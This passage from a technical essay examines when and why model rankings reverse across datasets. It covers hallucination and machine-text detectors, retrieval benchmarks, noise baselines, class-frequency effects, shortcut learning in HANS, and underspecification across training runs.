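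The negative rho looks like a strong reversal, but it compares a real ranking on HaluBench with a RAGTruth ranking that may be mostly noise, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu found no method significantly better than chance on RAGTruth. DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 on HaluBench, at the top of the remaining 18 methods, but only 0.47 and 0.46 on RAGTruth, near the bottom. The methods that fell furthest are closely related, though. They all train a classifier on the same model's hidden states, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. The same 18 methods have a rho of 0.57 between HaluBench and TruthfulQA, where text similarity was least useful among the four datasets with answers in the prompt.

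### Evidence that hallucination detection can transfer

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, report much better results. Their detector uses a second language model, the observer, which reads the passage, question and answer but writes nothing. A linear classifier then uses the observer's hidden states to estimate whether the answer is supported. They trained it only on RAGTruth and tested it on HaluEval with four different observers:

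| HaluEval task | AUROC across the four observers |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837–0.943 |
| Dialogue | 0.682–0.804 |
| Summarization | 0.643–0.704 |

The transfer is uneven but well above chance in every task. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the weaker dialogue scores, but it does contain summaries, so a shared task name did not guarantee good transfer. Text cues common to both datasets could partly explain the HaluEval result. Answer length is one candidate, because length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.712 on RAGTruth's question-answering task. Cues found only in HaluEval could not have helped, since the detector never trained on them.

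The detector also scored 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth itself, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu found almost nothing above chance. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 answers and reduced the hidden states to 512 numbers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth examples, 400 of them for training, and DRIFT had 49,164 input features. A classifier with so many features and so few examples can easily fit its training set without learning anything that generalizes. RAGTruth is therefore a poor example of a dataset where detection is impossible, and trained detectors may rank higher there with more training data.

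These transfer results concern one method, so they can't show whether a ranking changes. But Rathmayr and colleagues also compare their detector, using its largest observer, with LettuceDetect-large on each of RAGTruth's tasks. LettuceDetect-large is an existing model that marks unsupported passages in an answer. Both learned from RAGTruth's training data.

| RAGTruth task | LettuceDetect-large | Grounding Probe | Winner |
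|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 0.897 | 0.880 | LettuceDetect-large |
| Question answering | 0.855 | 0.858 | nearly tied |
| Summarization | 0.746 | 0.838 | Grounding Probe |

The best detector can change between tasks even within one collection that uses the same annotation scheme throughout. The lead on business descriptions is small, but a team that chose a detector for that task and then used it on summaries would lose about nine points of AUROC.

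### Detectors of machine-written text

Text detectors provide a cleaner test because many of them still work well on the second dataset. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained 12 detectors on each of two datasets to tell human answers from AI answers, then tested them on both. One dataset, HC3, contains answers by people and by ChatGPT. The other, ELI5, contains human answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and AI answers from the language model Mistral-7B.

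The datasets are similar, since about 69% of HC3's questions come from the same forum. Baidya and colleagues also matched the lengths of human and AI answers so that detectors could not tell them apart by length. The main differences are the model that wrote the AI answers and HC3's additional questions on subjects such as finance and medicine. The table gives the AUROC of six of the 12 detectors.

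| Detector | HC3 → HC3 | HC3 → ELI5 | ELI5 → ELI5 | ELI5 → HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on style features | **0.9996** | 0.863 | 0.9971 | 0.904 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.9995 | 0.830 | 0.9982 | 0.843 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | **0.974** | **0.9998** | **0.966** |
| ELECTRA | 0.9972 | 0.960 | 0.9975 | 0.932 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9968 | 0.958 | 0.9983 | 0.931 |
| BERT | 0.9947 | 0.949 | 0.9943 | 0.908 |

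For the 12 detectors trained on HC3, the in-domain and cross-domain rankings have a Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's tau of 0.48. Of the 66 pairs of detectors, 17 switch order. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, replaces XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, as the top detector in the cross-domain test. With training on ELI5, rho is 0.80, tau is 0.64, and RoBERTa ranks first in both tests.

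XGBoost leads RoBERTa by only 0.0002 on HC3, which is practically a tie, but a team that chose XGBoost for its HC3 score would have lost 11 points of AUROC on ELI5. HC3 was too easy to reveal the large differences between the best detectors that appeared on ELI5. The reversal between the convolutional network and BERT is clearer, as the convolutional network beat BERT by about half a point on HC3 and lost to it by 12 points on ELI5.

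The two cross-domain rankings, HC3 → ELI5 and ELI5 → HC3, correlate with a rho of 0.96, and their top four detectors are the same, in the same order. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a cross-domain test in one direction would be a better guide to the other direction than an in-domain score. This is only a promising observation, because it comes from one pair of datasets and many of the detectors are related.

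As with the capsule images, the best model also depends on the metric. RoBERTa has the highest AUROC for HC3 → ELI5, but at the default cut-off of 0.5 its accuracy is 79.7%, compared with 88.4% for DistilBERT. RoBERTa ranks the texts better but scores too many human answers above the cut-off, so DistilBERT is the better choice for a user who keeps the default.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, tested 14 detectors on 32,000 texts from four domains: scientific abstracts, stories, news and customer reviews. Half were by people and half by recent language models, with equal numbers in every domain. Zhao and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. The probability that detector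 l classifies text i correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ · (θₗ − βᵢ))),

where θₗ is a list of the detector's abilities, βᵢ describes the text's difficulty, and αᵢ says how much each ability matters for that text. Detector A is then more likely than detector B to get text i right exactly when αᵢ · (θ_A − θ_B) is positive. With a single ability that always helps, A would be ahead on every text or on none. With several abilities, A can be ahead on texts that reward one ability and behind on texts that reward another, so a different mix of texts can reverse the ranking.

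Zhao and colleagues chose five abilities and found that the detectors' strengths varied between domains in ways that the overall ranking did not fully capture. They considered no number smaller than two, so their choice of five does not show that one ability would have been too few. The differences between domains also do not show how often detectors changed rank. The pattern of detector performance was much the same on a subset of 2,088 texts as on the full set, but those texts were chosen to represent the whole benchmark. The study therefore gives a plausible explanation of how detectors could change rank, but weaker evidence than the 12-detector comparison that they often do.

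### Keyword and neural search

A well-known older case comes from search engines. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) compared BM25, a keyword-matching formula, with neural retrievers on 18 datasets. Most of the neural retrievers were trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions. The task in every dataset is to find relevant documents for a query, but the datasets differ in subject, length and type of query. They include scientific claims, financial questions and arguments.

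On MS MARCO, the neural retriever TAS-B scored 0.408 and BM25 scored 0.228 on a measure that rewards putting relevant documents near the top. On average across the 18 datasets, TAS-B did slightly worse than BM25, but the order varied between datasets. TAS-B was ahead on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and far behind on Touché-2020, a set of arguments on controversial topics. Although these two kinds of system changed order, the same system ranked first both on MS MARCO and on average elsewhere. It was a hybrid that used BM25 to find candidates and a neural model to reorder them.

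Some of BM25's advantage may have come from the labels. Annotators usually judge only documents that earlier search systems found, and many of those systems matched keywords. A relevant document worded differently from the query could therefore count as a mistake when a neural system retrieved it.

The 2021 result no longer describes the best neural retrievers. E5, which Wang, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, beat BM25's average score on BEIR without any labelled training data, and later models increased the lead considerably. Many of these later models also trained on some of BEIR's datasets, so their scores are partly in-domain and do not show how well they would rank documents in an unfamiliar collection.

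## Telling a reversal from noise, difficulty and class frequency

Some of the reversals in the previous section are based on a few models or on very small leads, so they may be noise. A harder target or a different mix of classes can also make ordinary results look like a failure to transfer.

### How uncertain a rank correlation is

Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval for a rho between n models. It converts rho to

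z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of z, converted back to the scale of rho. With the 11 capsule endoscopy models, the standard error is 1/√8, or about 0.35.

| Comparison | Rho | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-Capsule with CV2024 | 0.19 | −0.46 to 0.71 |
| Kvasir-Capsule with Galar | 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.92 |

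The intervals overlap over most of their length, but overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. The two z values are 0.67 apart, and the standard error of that gap is about 0.5 if the two correlations are independent. A gap of 1.35 standard errors could easily be chance. This test is only rough because both correlations use the Kvasir-Capsule ranking and so are not quite independent. With 50 models, the interval around 0.70 would narrow to between 0.52 and 0.82.

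Fisher's interval treats the 11 models as a random sample from a larger population, which suits a researcher who wants to know how other models would behave. A team choosing among these 11 instead wants to know whether they would keep their order with new test examples or after retraining.

### Repeated training and resampled test sets

Retraining with several random seeds shows how much of a lead is due to chance in training. The main experiment in *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods for choosing or weighting the data that a language model learns from during reinforcement learning with uniform sampling, which treats all the data alike. After three seeds, topk led the four methods that select data. After 12, it had fallen below uniform sampling and another method, difffilter, was ahead.

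Liang and colleagues paired the runs by seed and calculated each method's average lead over uniform sampling. Over 12 seeds, difffilter led by 0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.82. That width implies that the lead had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across seeds. With three seeds, the same variation would give an interval of about ±2.9 points, yet the average scores of all nine methods lie within 0.97 points of each other. The three-seed order was therefore almost worthless as evidence. Even with 12 seeds, none of the eight intervals excludes zero.

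Researchers use the *bootstrap* to estimate how much a ranking depends on the choice of test examples, which varying the seed does not show. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, score every model on it, and repeat this many times. The share of draws in which model A beats model B shows how secure A's lead is. Every model must be scored on the same draws, so that a draw with many easy examples helps them all. If one patient supplied many examples, researchers should draw whole patients instead of single examples, because a model's answers for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together.

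Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, compared 12 algorithms that predict events from hospital records. They resampled the patients 2,000 times and also resampled the prediction tasks. They did not bootstrap repeated training because it would have taken too much computation, so their intervals leave out variation between training runs and are probably too narrow.

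### How much reordering to expect without a shift

The split-half method provides a noise baseline. An evaluator randomly splits the source test set in half, ranks the models on each half and calculates rho between the two rankings. Both halves come from the same domain, so any disagreement is noise.

Each half has only half the examples, so the result understates how reliable the full test set is. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves correlate at r, the estimated reliability of the full set is 2r/(1 + r), so an r of 0.6 gives 0.75. Noise in both datasets then limits the agreement between them:

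observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(source reliability × target reliability).

If both reliabilities are 0.75, the observed correlation will average about 0.75 even when the models' true order is the same on both datasets. An observed correlation of 0.70 would then not be evidence of a shift, but one of 0.19 might be. These formulas apply to correlations between scores and are approximate for ranks.

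Pollet and McDermott provide another baseline, the share of model pairs that change order between tasks within one dataset. For each of two US hospital datasets, MIMIC-IV and NWICU, they defined ten clinical tasks, such as predicting kidney injury, and generated ten more by asking whether a randomly chosen event would occur within a randomly chosen time.

Their *task-level reversal rate* is the share of comparisons in which the winner on a single task is not the winner on average. Let Δᵢⱼₜ be algorithm i's AUROC minus algorithm j's on task t, and let Δ̄ᵢⱼ be the average of that difference over all T tasks. With M algorithms,

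R = (number of cases where Δᵢⱼₜ · Δ̄ᵢⱼ < 0) / (T · M(M − 1)/2).

Twelve algorithms make 66 pairs, so ten tasks give 660 comparisons.

| Dataset | Tasks | Reversal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | generated | 8.3% | 4.5–10.6% |
| MIMIC-IV | clinical | 15.2% | 10.2–17.7% |
| NWICU | generated | 10.9% | 7.7–15.5% |
| NWICU | clinical | 16.7% | 10.9–19.7% |

If 15% of model pairs change order between one task in one hospital and one task in another, that is no more than the change between clinical tasks within a single hospital dataset. Single-task results must be compared with other single-task results, because averages over ten tasks are less noisy.

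The higher reversal rates on clinical tasks could partly be noise. Pollet and McDermott accepted clinical tasks with as few as 40 cases of the rarer outcome, but required at least 150 for generated tasks. By their rule of thumb, the standard error of an AUROC can reach 0.08 with 40 cases and 0.04 with 150. But their published MIMIC-IV scores suggest that noise is not the main cause. Only 7 of the 66 pairs reverse on the clinical task with the fewest cases, circulatory failure (45), while 16 reverse on the one with the most, hospital readmission (11,283).

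Some algorithms do seem to suit particular tasks. BEHRT has the lowest average on the MIMIC-IV clinical tasks but comes fifth at predicting death within 90 days of discharge. It uses only information that changes slowly, such as diagnoses, which plausibly matters more for long-term outcomes. Rankings were also more similar across the two hospitals when the clinical question was the same (an average tau of 0.60) than when it differed (0.44). However, that result covers only six questions, and the gap shrinks to 0.05 when the comparison uses all the unmatched pairs of tasks, which have an average tau of 0.55.

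### Harder targets

A model's score can fall on the target because the model transfers badly or because the target is harder for all models. Calderon and colleagues use two measures to separate these causes. The *source drop* is the model's in-domain score on the source minus its cross-domain score. The *target drop* is the score of the same kind of model trained and tested on the target, minus the cross-domain score.

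In their made-up train-by-test matrix, the model trained on A scores 75 on both B and C:

| Tested on | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| B | 90 − 75 = 15 | 80 − 75 = 5 |
| C | 90 − 75 = 15 | 70 − 75 = −5 |

The source drops are the same, but training on the target would have helped only on B. The source drop equals the target drop plus the difference between the two in-domain scores, so a hard target produces a large source drop even when transfer is perfect.

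Calderon and colleagues measured source and target drops for 21 models across more than 14,000 domain shifts. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the worst source drop was 35.3 points for the best fine-tuned model and 37.0 for GPT-3.5, which makes them look equally fragile. But the worst target drop was 32.4 points for the fine-tuned model and only 2.4 for GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned model transferred badly, while GPT-3.5 lost points because some domains are harder and would have lost nearly as many with worked examples from the target domain.

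They conclude that models given a few worked examples often overtake fine-tuned models across domains. Their results support this only for the two tasks in which GPT-3.5 overtook the fine-tuned model. In plain sentiment analysis, five of the seven few-shot models in their main comparison beat the best fine-tuned model cross-domain, but none did in-domain. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, at least four overtook it. Some of these leads are small. With 600 test examples, a score near 92% has a standard error of about one point, so GPT-3.5's 1.2-point lead in sentiment analysis could be due to chance. GPT-4's 3.0-point lead is harder to attribute to chance.

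The two drops also help to locate the cause of a reversal. Here is another made-up case, for two models trained on A and tested on B:

| | In-domain on A | In-domain on B | Trained on A, tested on B | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 70 | 68 | 22 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 85 | 75 | 72 | 13 | 3 |

Model 1 leads by five points on A and trails by four on B. The ranking changes because B suits model 2 better, and model 2 would also have won if both had trained on B. The target drops are almost equal, and neither model loses much in transfer. The source drops alone would make model 1 look less robust, so an evaluator needs labelled training data from the target to identify the cause.

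### Class frequency and thresholds

Metrics such as F1 depend on how common each class is and on the threshold above which a detector flags an answer. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six hallucination detectors on answers from four small language models in three domains. The models hallucinated in 93% of answers to a set of misleading questions (which Cherif calls the scientific domain), 74% of answers to open-domain questions and 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions.

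Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 in one domain and applied it in all three. The table shows the average F1 of the six detectors. The last column, calculated from the hallucination rates, gives the F1 of a rule that flags every answer.

| Tested on | Threshold from commonsense | Threshold from open-domain | Threshold from scientific | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
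| Open-domain | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Class frequency explains most of the matrix, as Cherif recognises. The thresholds seem to transfer very well between the open-domain and scientific questions and to fail on commonsense, but the rule that flags everything shows the same pattern and beats the detectors in the two domains where hallucinations are common. By AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, the detectors did best on commonsense, averaging 0.66, although that domain had only five hallucinations, all from one language model.

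The matrix averages the six detectors, so it cannot show whether they changed places. A simple calculation shows that class frequency alone can make them do so. Suppose a detector catches a share t of hallucinations and wrongly flags a share f of correct answers. If a share p of all answers are hallucinations, then

F1 = 2pt / (pt + p + (1 − p)f).

| Detector | Catches (t) | False alarms (f) | F1 when p = 50% | F1 when p = 5% |
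|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 30% | **0.82** | 0.24 |
| Y | 60% | 5% | 0.73 | **0.47** |

X outperforms Y when hallucinations are common, and Y outperforms X when they are rare, even though each detector's score distribution within each class of answer is unchanged. Pure label shift like this would not change either detector's AUROC.

*Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about class frequency. The methods it tests predict which genes regulate which others by scoring a list of candidate gene pairs. If the list includes only pairs that start with a known regulator, true links make up a larger share of it. Kendiukhov compared six methods on three lists in each of three tissues and found that in 22 of 135 pairwise comparisons (16.3%), the two methods changed order from one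 list to another.

To find the cause, Kendiukhov writes one method's lead over another as Δ = b · g, where b is the share of true links (the base rate) and g is the lead divided by that share. The change in the lead between two lists then splits into two terms:

Δ₂ − Δ₁ = (b₂ − b₁)g₁ + b₂(g₂ − g₁).

The first term represents the base rate and the second represents discrimination, or how well the methods tell true links from false ones. The discrimination term worked against the original leader in all 22 reversals, and the base-rate term did so in none. Kendiukhov concludes that changes in discrimination caused the reversals.

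The formula guarantees most of this result, so it is weaker than it looks. The base rate is always positive, so Δ can change sign only if g does, and every reversal must count as a change in discrimination. If the shorter list has the higher base rate, the base-rate term can only increase the original lead. The formula would also give the wrong explanation for detectors X and Y. X's lead in F1 is 0.09 at a base rate of 50% and −0.23 at 5%, so g goes from 0.18 to −4.7 and the reversal counts as a change in discrimination, although only the base rate changed. Kendiukhov may still be right about the gene networks, but the decomposition does not show it. A better test would be to resample one list until its base rate matches the other's and then rank the methods again.

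The study's other reversal rates are more informative. Changing the tissue reversed 19.3% of comparisons, and changing the reference network used as the answer key reversed 32.1%. Changing how the software matched gene names reversed none of 165 comparisons. Kendiukhov compares the 16.3% with the 50% expected if the order were random. This shows that the rankings agree more often than chance would predict, but the split-half rate would be the right baseline for judging whether the reversals are real. The six methods also include random baselines, whose order among themselves is due to chance.

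### What goes into the average

Two evaluators can rank the same models differently because they average different benchmarks or weight them differently. Liang and colleagues scored nine training configurations of one language model on 12 benchmarks in maths, logic and science, giving each subject equal weight. They then ranked the same runs by the average of only six benchmarks, five in maths and one in science. The rank correlation (rho) between the two rankings was −0.33. Topk and diffband ranked highest on the six-benchmark average, while gfpo and difffilter ranked highest on the full one. Diffband had the highest score in logic and the lowest in science, so its position depends heavily on how the subjects are weighted.

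When Liang and colleagues kept all 12 benchmarks and changed only the weights, rho stayed at 0.88, so they attribute the reordering mainly to the missing logic tests. I find this plausible, but the rho of −0.33 is very uncertain, since Fisher's interval for nine configurations runs from about −0.82 to 0.43. The top and bottom configurations also differed by only 0.90 points on the smaller average, after three seeds each, so much of that ranking may be noise.

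Which detector ranks first in HalluScan also depends on how the results are averaged. When Cherif pooled all the answers, a detector that asks the language model to rate its own answer scored an AUROC of 0.688, against 0.638 for one that checks whether repeated answers agree. When Cherif averaged the AUROCs from each combination of language model and domain, the second detector scored higher, 0.686 to 0.627. Its advantage there comes partly from the commonsense domain, which has five hallucinations. The 95% interval for the difference between the two detectors includes zero, so neither is clearly better.

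### Checks before blaming a shift

A change of order between two datasets should pass these checks before anyone puts it down to a shift in how inputs relate to labels or in which features the models rely on:

1. Score both datasets in the same way, with the same models, classes, metric and labelling rules. If the scores are averages over several subjects, include the same subjects with the same weights.
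2. Retrain the models with several seeds and bootstrap both test sets. Count a pair as reversed only if one model's lead on the source and the other's lead on the target each hold in at least 95% of the repeats.
3. Compare the share of reversed pairs with the share between random halves of the source, using test sets of equal size.
4. Rank the models again by AUROC, and by the original metric after resampling the target to the source's class frequencies. If the old order returns, the mix of classes or the choice of threshold probably explains the reversal, and setting new thresholds may be enough to fix it.
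5. If the target has enough labelled data, train the models on it as well. If they rank there as they did in the cross-domain test, the target suits different models. If the source order returns, the reversal arose in the transfer.

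## How a shift reverses a ranking

A reversal that passes all these checks probably comes from the shift itself. The target domain may contain more of the inputs on which the model that won in the source domain does worse than the other model. Or the correct labels may change, so that some of the winner's right answers become wrong.

### The change in one model's lead

Take two trained models, F and G, and let d(x) be F's expected advantage at input x, meaning the probability that F labels x correctly minus the probability that G does. (These are probabilities because annotators may label identical inputs differently.) If p(x) is the share of examples with input x, F's lead in accuracy is the sum of p(x) · d(x) over all inputs. With subscripts S for source and T for target,

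source lead = Σ p_S(x) · d_S(x)

target lead = Σ p_T(x) · d_T(x).

Subtracting the first from the second, then adding and subtracting Σ p_T(x) · d_S(x), gives

target lead − source lead = Σ (p_T(x) − p_S(x)) · d_S(x) + Σ p_T(x) · (d_T(x) − d_S(x)).

The first sum is the effect of changed inputs, and the second is the effect of a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and labels. The second sum is zero under pure covariate shift, and the first is zero if only P(Y|X) changes. Label shift usually contributes to both. If F leads on the source, the ranking reverses when the total of the two sums is negative and larger in magnitude than F's lead.

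Suppose F and G classify reviews, and F is better on short reviews but worse on long ones.

| | Short / long reviews | F on short / long | G on short / long | F overall | G overall | F's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 90% / 10% | 95 / 60 | 90 / 75 | 91.5 | 88.5 | **+3** |
| Target with new inputs | 50% / 50% | 95 / 60 | 90 / 75 | 77.5 | 82.5 | **−5** |
| Target with new labels | 90% / 10% | 85 / 60 | 90 / 75 | 82.5 | 88.5 | **−6** |

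In the second row, both models keep the same accuracy on each kind of review. The first sum is −0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × (−15) = −8 points, which turns F's lead of 3 into a deficit of 5. In the third row, the mix of reviews is the same as on the source, but F's advantage on short reviews falls from +5 to −5 points, so the second sum is 0.9 × (−10) = −9 points.

New labels could lower F's score on short reviews by ten points without changing G's. Suppose there are two possible labels and the target's annotators give 10% of the short reviews the opposite label. Half of these are reviews that only F got right on the source, and half are reviews that both models got right. F loses ten points, while G gains five on the first half and loses five on the second.

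If both changes happen at once, F trails by 10, a swing of 13 points. The formula attributes 8 of these to the inputs and 5 to the labels. An equally valid version, which uses d_T in the first sum and p_S in the second, attributes 4 to the inputs and 9 to the labels. An evaluator who reports the split therefore needs to say which version they used.

The formula also needs a value of d_S for every target input. If the source has no long reviews, nobody knows how its annotators would have labelled them, and the split is undefined. One solution is to have people label a sample of target inputs following the source's instructions. Scoring both models against these labels and the target's own labels gives an estimate of the second sum.

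This arithmetic works for accuracy and other scores that average over examples, but not for F1 or AUROC. The same algebra can split a single model's loss, but any loss that F and G share doesn't affect the lead.

### Shortcuts

Shortcuts can produce large reversals. Suppose one model recognises cows by their shape and scores 85% on every test set. A second model uses only the background, so it is right when the background is typical for the animal and wrong otherwise. If 95% of the source images and 60% of the target images have typical backgrounds, the second model leads by 10 points on the source and trails by 25 on the target. The ranking reverses only if fewer than 85% of the target images have typical backgrounds.

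A shortcut can act through either sum. If the animal is clearly visible, the correct label for a cow on sand is "cow" in both domains, but such pictures are more common in the target, so the change is in the inputs. If the picture is too blurred to show anything but sand, the correct label may usually be "camel" in one domain and "cow" in the other, so the change is in the labels for the same input.

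Sometimes a model must use the shortcut to achieve the highest accuracy on the source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, in which case ignoring the ink would lower accuracy on the source, but new patients' photographs would have no ink.

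Models also learn shortcuts that they do not need. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which the stable feature always gives the right answer. In one, a linear classifier sorted handwritten digits into two groups of five, with an extra input that imitated background colour. The more closely the colour matched the group in training, the lower the classifier's accuracy when the researchers reversed the match at test time.

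They trace this to two kinds of imbalance. The first is geometric. Separating the many typical examples by shape alone takes larger weights than separating the few atypical ones, so a classifier that keeps its weights small will rely mostly on colour. The second is statistical. When typical examples greatly outnumber atypical ones, training reduces the classifier's reliance on colour slowly and normally stops before eliminating it. When neither imbalance was present, the linear classifiers in these simple tasks did not rely on colour at all, so the presence of a shortcut in the data does not show that a model uses it.

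Using an unstable feature doesn't always reduce performance on the target data either. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) discusses an earlier comparison on 16 tabular datasets, in which models that used every available feature did better on both source and shifted data than models restricted to causes of the outcome. The paper attributes this to hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome. For example, if the rules for food aid differ between states and the data do not record the state, a feature that varies by state can stand in for the missing rule. A model that drops this feature because it is not a cause may rank lower on both source and shifted data.

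### The HANS test

A well-known example of a shortcut comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, a large dataset for this task, were using word overlap, answering "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. Such a model would correctly infer from "the nurse and the pilot left" that the pilot left, but would also infer from "the nurse thanked the pilot" that the pilot thanked the nurse.

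MNLI contains little evidence against the overlap rule. Of its 392,702 training examples, 2,158 support the rule and only 261 contradict it. If the MNLI test set has a similar mix, a model that got every contradicting example wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The overlap rule applies to every pair but gives the right answer for only half of them. They tested four models trained on MNLI: BERT, a pretrained language model, and three older designs. All four were nearly perfect on the pairs where the rule works but mostly scored below 10% on the rest, where guessing would give 50%.

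Part of the ranking changed too. On MNLI, BERT scored 84.1%, ESIM 77.3%, DA 72.4% and SPINN 67.0%. But SPINN came first on the HANS pairs where the premise contains the hypothesis as an unbroken run of words yet does not entail it. BERT was slightly behind, while ESIM and DA were close to zero. In one such pair, the premise is "the senator near the lawyer danced" and the hypothesis is "the lawyer danced". SPINN takes a grammatical parse of each sentence as input, so it does not treat those three words in the premise as a unit.

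The human answers suggest that the cause was mainly the change in inputs rather than a different labelling convention. Three linguists agreed with the HANS labels 97% of the time. Crowdworkers agreed less often (76%), but were about equally accurate whether the rule worked or failed.

The McCoy team then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS, though DA still failed on some pairs because it ignores word order. Most of the failure therefore came from the training data rather than the architectures, and a HANS ranking means little unless the models have had similar exposure to such examples. The added examples could also teach a new shortcut. When none of the added passive sentences implied the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on passives that did.

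### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on fresh source data. Retrained models may then behave very differently on the target, and because their source scores are nearly equal, even a small shift can determine their order. By contrast, if the best source model has to use a shortcut, retraining should produce the same defect every time.

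One of their examples is a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, case numbers determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.1, and so does a β of 0.6 with a D of 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard equations, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak for the first pair of values and 1.5% for the second.

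McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found the same problem in language models. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. The HANS rows cover sentence pairs that share all their words, but not in an unbroken run, and for which the overlap rule gives the wrong label.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
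|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all such pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A gap of barely one point on MNLI grew to 50 points on these pairs, but every run failed on the passives.

These runs also weaken part of the earlier HANS result. On the pairs where SPINN narrowly beat BERT, the 100 BERT runs scored from 1% to 14%, so another BERT run might well have beaten SPINN. SPINN's lead over ESIM and DA on these pairs is more convincing, though I would still want to see those models retrained.

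Single runs are a poor basis for comparing architectures on a target like this. Suppose another architecture scores ten points higher than BERT on the shared-word pairs on average, and both vary between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the scores are roughly normal, comparing one run of each will rank BERT first about 28% of the time. Comparing averages of ten runs each reduces that to about 3%.

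D'Amour and colleagues found smaller differences in image classification. Across 50 runs of ResNet-50, an image classifier, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ImageNet, 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies of its images and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The runs' ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of their ranking on the pixelated images. They also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure and differ only in which of several nearly interchangeable gene variants they use. The models' rankings on British participants and on other participants were only weakly correlated (rho = 0.135).

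A ranking can reverse even when accuracy is "on the line", meaning that models' target accuracy rises roughly linearly with their source accuracy. When models nearly tie on the source, their order on the target depends on how far each one falls above or below the line.

### Later work on repeated training

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) shows that the small differences between runs on the source domain are mostly noise. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and split the test set in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

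Under a shift, some of the differences between copies of the same model are real. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, after removing the noise from the finite test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.071 on ImageNetV2 and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. The variation on sketches is enough to reorder closely matched models, but it is much smaller than the 12 points on the HANS pairs. Underspecification is therefore a serious problem for some targets and a minor one for others. Jordan does not know why variation rises with shift.

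*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 BERT runs, one that used syntax and one that treated sentences more like bags of words. It cites Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the training loss, so moving from one group's weights to the other's means passing through models with higher loss. This suggests that chance early in fine-tuning can commit a run to one strategy.

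All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied the pretraining instead. They trained 278 small language models on statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the random seed, and the final losses were all within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between pairs of cities, using only pairs where both cities were in the Americas or both were outside them.

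On new in-domain examples, the median model scored 89%. On examples that mixed the two regions, the models' best scores ranged from 7% to 50%. In-domain accuracy correlated only moderately (0.51) with performance on the mixed examples.

The difference seems to come from how the models represent the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation, the models' mixed-region accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs left it at about 7%. This is good evidence about the cause, but the task is artificial. Yang and Park repeated only the copying result in ordinary language models, so the sevenfold range may not be typical.

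### Why distance does not pick the winner

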